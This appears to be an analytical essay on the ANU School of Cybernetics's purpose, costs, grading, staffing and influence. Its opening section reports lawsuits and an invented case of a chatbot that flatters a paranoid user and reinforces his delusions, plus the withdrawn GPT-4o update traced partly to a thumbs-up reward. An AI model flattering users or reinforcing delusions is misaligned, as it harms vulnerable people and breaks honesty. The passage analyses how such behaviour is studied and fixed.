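In October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated cases (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states allege that the company made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that it then reinforced their delusions. OpenAI replied that it has strong protections for young users and that no system can be perfect. The following invented case shows how the two approaches would handle such a complaint.

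A man who lives alone tells a chatbot that his neighbours are watching him through his wifi router. The chatbot says he is right to be careful. He returns every night for two months with more evidence, the chatbot helps him organise it, and he stops answering his sister's calls.

An alignment researcher would call the chatbot's behaviour sycophancy and try to measure it. She might write 500 conversations in which a simulated user grows more paranoid, and count how often the model goes along with him. If the cause turned out to be raters who preferred agreeable answers, she could change the reward, retrain the model and rerun the conversations. A fall from 30% to 2% would be good evidence that the fix worked. But her conversations might last twenty messages instead of two months, and they would leave out the sister. If the company wanted above all to keep people talking, the model might even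 be behaving as its makers intended.

Someone from the school would probably start with the man, his sister and the company. They might ask what the company measures, because if it counts hours of use, a man who types until three in the morning looks like a satisfied customer. They might also ask who could have stepped in and how that person would have known to. These questions might lead to a limit on late-night sessions or a way for relatives to raise the alarm. The answers wouldn't show whether the model agrees with 3% of deluded users or 30%, why it agrees, or whether the next version is any better.

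Both approaches would have helped in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users too much. OpenAI later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed. Users liked agreement, their ratings went into training, and the model became more agreeable. The school teaches people to look for this kind of feedback loop. Finding which reward had contributed, and checking that the problem was gone, took people who could train and test the model.

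The school's research has at least touched on this problem. Coggins and colleagues found that OpenAI's framework had not prioritised 21 categories, including "Overreliance and unsafe use", the one that best fits the case of the man and his chatbot.

### Should the school do this research?

Alignment researchers have not published any well-known assessment of the school. The lack of one is weak evidence about the school's quality, because alignment researchers seldom review teaching programs and most of them work on problems the school doesn't claim to solve.

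The school can also reply that it never set out to do technical research on models. It describes the 3A Institute's mission as training practitioners who can take AI-powered systems to scale safely, and its PhD program covers how people design, build, adopt and regulate technology. This is a fair reply, since schools of public health aren't judged by whether they invent vaccines.

Anyone who gives assurance about AI systems will increasingly need to read a developer's test results and notice what the tests left out, just as a public-health graduate needs to be able to read a vaccine trial. The technical part of the school's master's degree prepares students better for checking a garden sensor than for checking a chatbot.

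## Have the school's results and influence justified its cost?

### Influence outside the university

Bell was the school's most direct link to government. At the end of 2018 she joined the National Science and Technology Council, which advises the prime minister. In an interview with How at the school's launch four years later, she discussed the cybernetics-informed advice she gave there, but the article contains no example of it. She was appointed only about fifteen months after the 3A Institute opened, so the appointment probably owed more to her years at Intel than to the institute's work.

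The school's short courses have reached many more people. According to the ANU School of Cybernetics' *AFR AI Awards Finalist* (2025), its programs and training have reached over 1,000 professionals and leaders, including members of parliament. The school adds in its review of 2025 that many of that year's participants were public servants. It also ran a day-long workshop with the Commonwealth Bank on future threats, and co-wrote a white paper on early-warning systems with authors from the World Economic Forum and the World Meteorological Organization.

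All of this describes the school's activity rather than its effects. The school says it influences AI policy nationally, but neither account names a law, guideline or procedure that changed as a result. The invitation to a parliamentary inquiry on AI in education shows only that parliament wanted to hear from the school. A few examples of changes that participants made at work after a short course would be better evidence than the number of participants, and should be fairly easy to collect. For instance, a phone call six months later could reveal that a public servant had added a human check to her department's automated payment system.

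The ANU School of Cybernetics' *The Next Chapter for our Alumni* (2026) describes a lunch where guests tried to match alumni with their current occupations. A list of those occupations would be worth publishing, since the school's original aim was to train practitioners. The school's review of 2025 instead highlights an alumnus who appeared in a television series and an alumna who won a science-communication award. These are nice achievements, but they have little to do with whether anyone manages AI more safely.

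The school has had some outside recognition. The Australian Financial Review named it a finalist in the research and education category of its 2025 AI awards, the same year the newspaper published Julie Hare's reports on the school's grades. In September 2026 the ANU School of Cybernetics (2026) announced that Daniell had won election to a global role in systems research, which suggests people in neighbouring fields respect her work.

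The best evidence in the school's favour is probably ANU's decision in 2025 to reaccredit the master's degree for five years, because somebody had to examine the course itself. Australian universities accredit their own courses, but the Australian Government's *Higher Education Standards Framework (Threshold Standards) 2021* requires scrutiny that is independent of the staff who run the course. It also requires a full review at least every seven years, covering content, assessment and how much students have learned.

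The school quotes three fragments of the review: the course is "absolutely exemplary", systems thinking in governance "is essential", and more universities "ought to be teaching this". The first is high praise, but the second is about governance in general, and a review could contain all three and still recommend large changes. The full text would show whether this one did, and what the reviewers thought of the grades.

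### What the school cost in 2023

Hare published the most damaging figures in July 2026. They come from confidential ANU documents. A person familiar with the documents told her that senior staff used them to see how much their schools cost or earned. The table uses these figures, with one correction to the cost of cybernetics.

| School, 2023 | Students | Revenue | Costs | Result per student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
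| Cybernetics | 28.2 | $258,000 | $6.7 million | −$228,000 |
| Computing | 1,700 | $60 million | $35 million | +$15,000 |
| Music | 138 | $3 million | $6 million | −$22,000 |

The Hare Report gives the cost of cybernetics as $7 million, but its margin of minus 2,494 per cent, a loss of 24.94 times the $258,000 revenue, implies a cost of about $6.7 million. That is $237,000 for each of the 28.2 full-time-equivalent students. Each student brought in about $9,000, so ANU had to cover the other $228,000. The article later puts the subsidy at $238,000, which is probably a slip. On either figure, a cybernetics student needed about ten times the subsidy of a music student, and cybernetics lost about twice as much as Music in total.

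Perhaps not all the costs should be divided among the students, because the school's staff also do research, teach short courses and hold public events. For example, ANU's research portal lists Daniell among more than a dozen investigators on a ten-year research partnership, and her time on it has little to do with the master's class. But even if only half of the costs were for teaching, ANU would still have spent about $119,000 on each cybernetics student, compared with $21,000 for each Computing student, which presumably includes Computing's research.

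The other activities also seem to have earned very little. The $258,000 is supposed to cover fees, philanthropy and research income together. According to Woroni, a short course costs $2,310, so 112 full-price places would have brought in the whole sum. Either few people paid that price in 2023, or the documents record some of the income elsewhere. Sponsors' gifts that arrived in an earlier year might also be missing from the 2023 figures. One year's accounts are weak evidence for judging a school, so it would be useful to see those for other years.

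Scholarships explain some of the low revenue. Woroni reports that most master's students receive $34,000 tax-free, and that all sixteen members of the first class received $50,000. ANU asked the paper to retract the article. Woroni instead amended it in January 2026 and apologised for not putting its claims about scholarships, staff-to-student ratios and appointments in context. ANU wouldn't tell Hare how many students had scholarships, and said only that the money generally came from "industry and general revenue". The conditions in the ANU School of Cybernetics' *School of Cybernetics Scholarship* (2025) are similarly vague, attributing the funding to the school and, "where applicable", its partners.

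Ending the scholarships would not have closed the gap. If all 28.2 students had paid the advertised fee of $39,925, they would have brought in about $1.1 million. The school would have needed about 168 students at that fee to cover its costs, even if the extra students cost nothing to teach, but the master's takes at most 20 a year.

### Did 30 per cent of students drop out?

Hare also reports a 30 per cent dropout rate, on the grounds that only 89 of the 121 people who ever enrolled in the master's have graduated. The other 32 are 26 per cent of the total, and many probably haven't dropped out. The whistleblower who supplied the data counted 15 students taking the degree in mid-2026 and another eight who were active but not enrolled that semester.

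If the 121 include all of these students, only nine of the 98 people who have graduated or left went without a degree, a dropout rate of about 9 per cent. If none of the eight inactive students returns, the rate rises to 16 per cent.

A bigger worry is that the degree hasn't grown. Sixteen students started in 2019, and the 121 enrolments over eight intakes average about 15 a year. One might expect a degree with generous scholarships to fill its 20 places if employers valued it.

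### Who bore the staff cuts?

Senator David Pocock asked ANU about hiring and promotions during its cost-cutting. ANU replied that the School of Cybernetics had made the largest budget cut of any academic unit in its college, including a headcount reduction of about 30 per cent.

According to the whistleblower's data, however, the school's academic staff grew from 18 to 22 full-time equivalents between 2023 and September 2025, while its professional staff (administrators and other non-academics) fell from 20 to 8. The total fell from 38 to 30, or 21 per cent. ANU's answer may still be accurate, because ANU counted people rather than full-time equivalents and perhaps used different dates. But ANU didn't mention that the cuts fell entirely on non-academic staff.

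Computing's academic staff fell from 90 to 68 while its professional staff stayed at 23, a 19 per cent drop overall. Cybernetics lost a similar share of its staff but gained academics. In 2023, Cybernetics had fewer than two students per academic, while Computing had about 19.

Some of the other staffing figures are less useful. Woroni compared the school's 28 academics with its 15 PhD students, but left out the master's students many of those academics teach. Hare's count of 79 people on the school's website includes PhD students, affiliates and honorary appointees. ANU declined to say which positions it paid for.

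### The high distinctions

In 2025 the whistleblower told ANU's academic board that 91 per cent of the school's grades since 2019 were high distinctions, the university's top grade. According to Woroni, the figures run to 2024, and the other grades were distinctions (7 per cent) and credits (2 per cent), with no fails or bare passes. Everyone in the first class received high distinctions.

ANU told Woroni that small cohorts "often have higher grades". Small class size alone can't explain these figures. Results vary more in small classes, so there should be some unusually bad years as well as good ones. Even if each student had a 50% chance of a high distinction, the chance of all sixteen students in a class getting one would be 1 in 65,536.

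The school's selective admissions are a better defence of its marks. It ranks applicants on a portfolio, a written application, a curriculum vitae and an interview, and staff then give those admitted a great deal of attention. Such students ought to do well, which weakens Woroni's objection that marks typically follow a bell curve.

Even so, a grade that nearly everyone receives does little to identify the best students, and the school relies on grades to choose its doctoral candidates. ANU counts a high distinction as 7 and a distinction as 6, so the school's average was about 6.9. The minimum of 6 for PhD applicants can't exclude many people.

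Academics outside ANU could check the grading by marking a sample of the work without seeing the original grades. National standards already require universities to compare their grading with that of comparable courses. This may be awkward for the school, which advertises its master's as the only one in the world, but examiners from design, engineering or public policy could each judge part of the work.

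The whistleblower also told Hare that he had found evidence of marks changing months after the school posted them. Appeals and late work can lead to such changes, and the article gives no details.

Claire Fenwicke, the editor of the news site Region Canberra, tried to find out how ANU had responded. In August 2025, she made a freedom-of-information request for messages about whether the board would investigate (correspondence in Fenwicke, 2025, *Cybernetics marking anomaly concerns, Academic Board*). She also asked for the school's staff and student numbers and the proportion of students on government-paid scholarships. ANU asked for more time, then proposed to charge her. In November it sent a notice, *Freedom Of Information Request 202500201* (2025), saying it intended to refuse the request unless she narrowed it.

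According to the notice, checking about 2,500 pages at five minutes each would take at least 480 hours, but the correct figure is about 208. That is still a lot of work, and ANU invited her to ask for specific documents instead. She didn't reply within the 14 days allowed, so ANU treated the request as withdrawn and released nothing. The episode is poor evidence of a cover-up, but it gave the public no new information about the grades.

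### Teachers without doctorates

Hare writes that six of the school's academics have no PhD, and that this breaks a rule of the national regulator, the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA). She says the rule requires anyone who teaches a master's course to have a doctorate.

A school can employ six academics without PhDs and comply with the law. Standard 3.2.3 of the Higher Education Standards Framework requires teaching staff to have a qualification one level above the course they teach, "or equivalent relevant academic or professional or practice-based experience and expertise". Supervisors of doctoral students need a doctorate or equivalent research experience. Under Standard 3.2.4, practitioners who fall short of these requirements may still teach specialised parts of a course if qualified staff oversee them.

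Whether the school complies depends on how ANU judged its staff's experience. TEQSA's *Guidance note* (2025) lists opaque or inconsistent decisions about equivalence as a possible sign of non-compliance. An older TEQSA *Guidance note*, on judging whether professional experience is equivalent to a degree, says that universities should have a policy and procedure for these decisions. ANU told Woroni that the school's appointments followed all relevant procedures, which may well be true but doesn't show why ANU considered any particular person's experience equivalent to a doctorate.

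Promotion to professor is a separate issue from Standard 3.2.3, which covers who may teach. Woroni reports that some of the school's staff became full professors within a few years, without a PhD or much research. A representative of the Australian Association of University Professors said professors normally have some combination of substantial research, teaching, postgraduate supervision and a reputation among other academics. The best-known case is the master's convenor, a former newspaper photographer with no university degree, who became a full professor in 2024.

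ANU suspended Bell in January 2026 over allegations of serious misconduct connected with that promotion. An independent investigation found on 25 March that the three allegations were not substantiated, and ANU reinstated her the next day. Future Campus' *The Week That Was* reported the outcome and named the investigator as Jane den Hollander, a former vice-chancellor of Deakin University. Hare's July article, the most detailed account of the school's problems, does not mention the outcome, which is a serious omission.

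The finding cleared Bell of those allegations, but it doesn't settle whether ANU should give ordinary professorships to people from outside academia. According to Woroni's *Another blow to Bell* (2026), ANU already had five-year, untenured "professor in practice" posts for people with notable careers and unusual qualifications. A new discipline that wants to teach practice has good reason to hire such people. If the school had used that title more, its critics would have had less to complain about.

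### Renew ANU

The school's loss of $6.4 million in a year attracted far more criticism than it otherwise would have because Bell, its founder, later led Renew ANU, the university's $250 million savings program. Bell said that ANU could not escape its deficits by enrolling more students. ANU lost more than 1,000 jobs in 2025, according to government data that Hare cites. It also proposed staff cuts and a redesign at the School of Music because Music's style of teaching was too expensive, though Music had lost less than half as much as cybernetics in 2023. ANU later dropped most of that plan.

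By then many staff were angry with Bell. *Top uni executives face the music after chief quits* (Shteyman and de Silva, 2025) reports that they cheered when they heard she had resigned. Hare's article on the school opens with Liz Allen, a demographer who campaigned against the cuts, finding a cybernetics graduate's lapel pin in a charity shop. Allen had her own dispute with ANU's leaders, and the university has since apologised to her, according to The Point's *ANU apologises to Liz Allen after indefensible treatment by its former leadership* (2026). That dispute wasn't about the school, but it helps explain why the pin was a trophy for her.

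ANU's published plans give only limited support to the natural suspicion that Bell had protected her own school. ANU's *Change Proposals and Consultation* (2025) shows that the College of Arts and Social Sciences, which includes Music, went through a formal restructure, while the college that includes cybernetics did not. But neither did the colleges of law, business, and Asia and the Pacific. ANU's *FAQs* says that all four colleges would meet their 2025 targets through retirements, attrition and control of vacancies. Closing the school would have saved less than 3 per cent of the $250 million.

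The Australian National Audit Office (2026) later found that ANU's council had approved the target without clear evidence that it was necessary or achievable. By February 2026 the program had cost $35.9 million, with reported annual salary savings of $74.8 million. ANU accepted the auditors' recommendations but denied that the council had failed to understand the university's financial problems.

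ANU's audited accounts for 2025 show a surplus of $116.3 million, and critics had argued all year that headline results like this made the cuts unnecessary. Future Campus' *ANU Debt Down On Stable Income* (2026) explains that ANU preferred an "underlying" result, which it said universities commonly use. The auditors found that ANU had no documented method for calculating that figure. They also found that government funding and student fees had not covered ANU's expenses since 2018, so the university was under long-term financial pressure.

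If ANU was not in immediate crisis, the comparison with Music may be a better argument for leaving Music alone than for cutting cybernetics. But a university whose main income doesn't cover its costs still needs a good reason to lose over $6 million a year on one small school.

### The case for a subsidy

Universities rightly subsidise some subjects with the profits from others. The former senior academic who saw a possible strategic case for cybernetics also told Hare that a not-for-profit university needs enough profitable courses to pay for those that matter academically or strategically. ANU sets budgets by college, and Computing's $24 million margin in 2023 could have covered the cybernetics loss nearly four times. But her case depended on cybernetics attracting more postgraduates, and an intake of about 15 a year is too small to matter much to ANU.

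A stronger argument is that most of the benefit could occur outside the university. The government had to repay more than $700 million to people wrongly charged under Robodebt. If the school's training prevented one failure of that size, the savings would cover a century of the school's losses at the 2023 rate. However, the same calculation would justify almost any training for public servants, including a much cheaper course. To defend its own training, the school needs evidence that the people it teaches notice problems that others miss, and that their departments act on them.

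ANU is still investing in the school but seems to want it to earn more. In August and September 2026, ANU was advertising a tenure-track post there in emerging technology and social robotics, and it listed "sustainable funding" among the school's aims. The new academic will cost about $146,000 to $222,000 a year, including superannuation. Five more master's students paying the full fee would roughly cover that.
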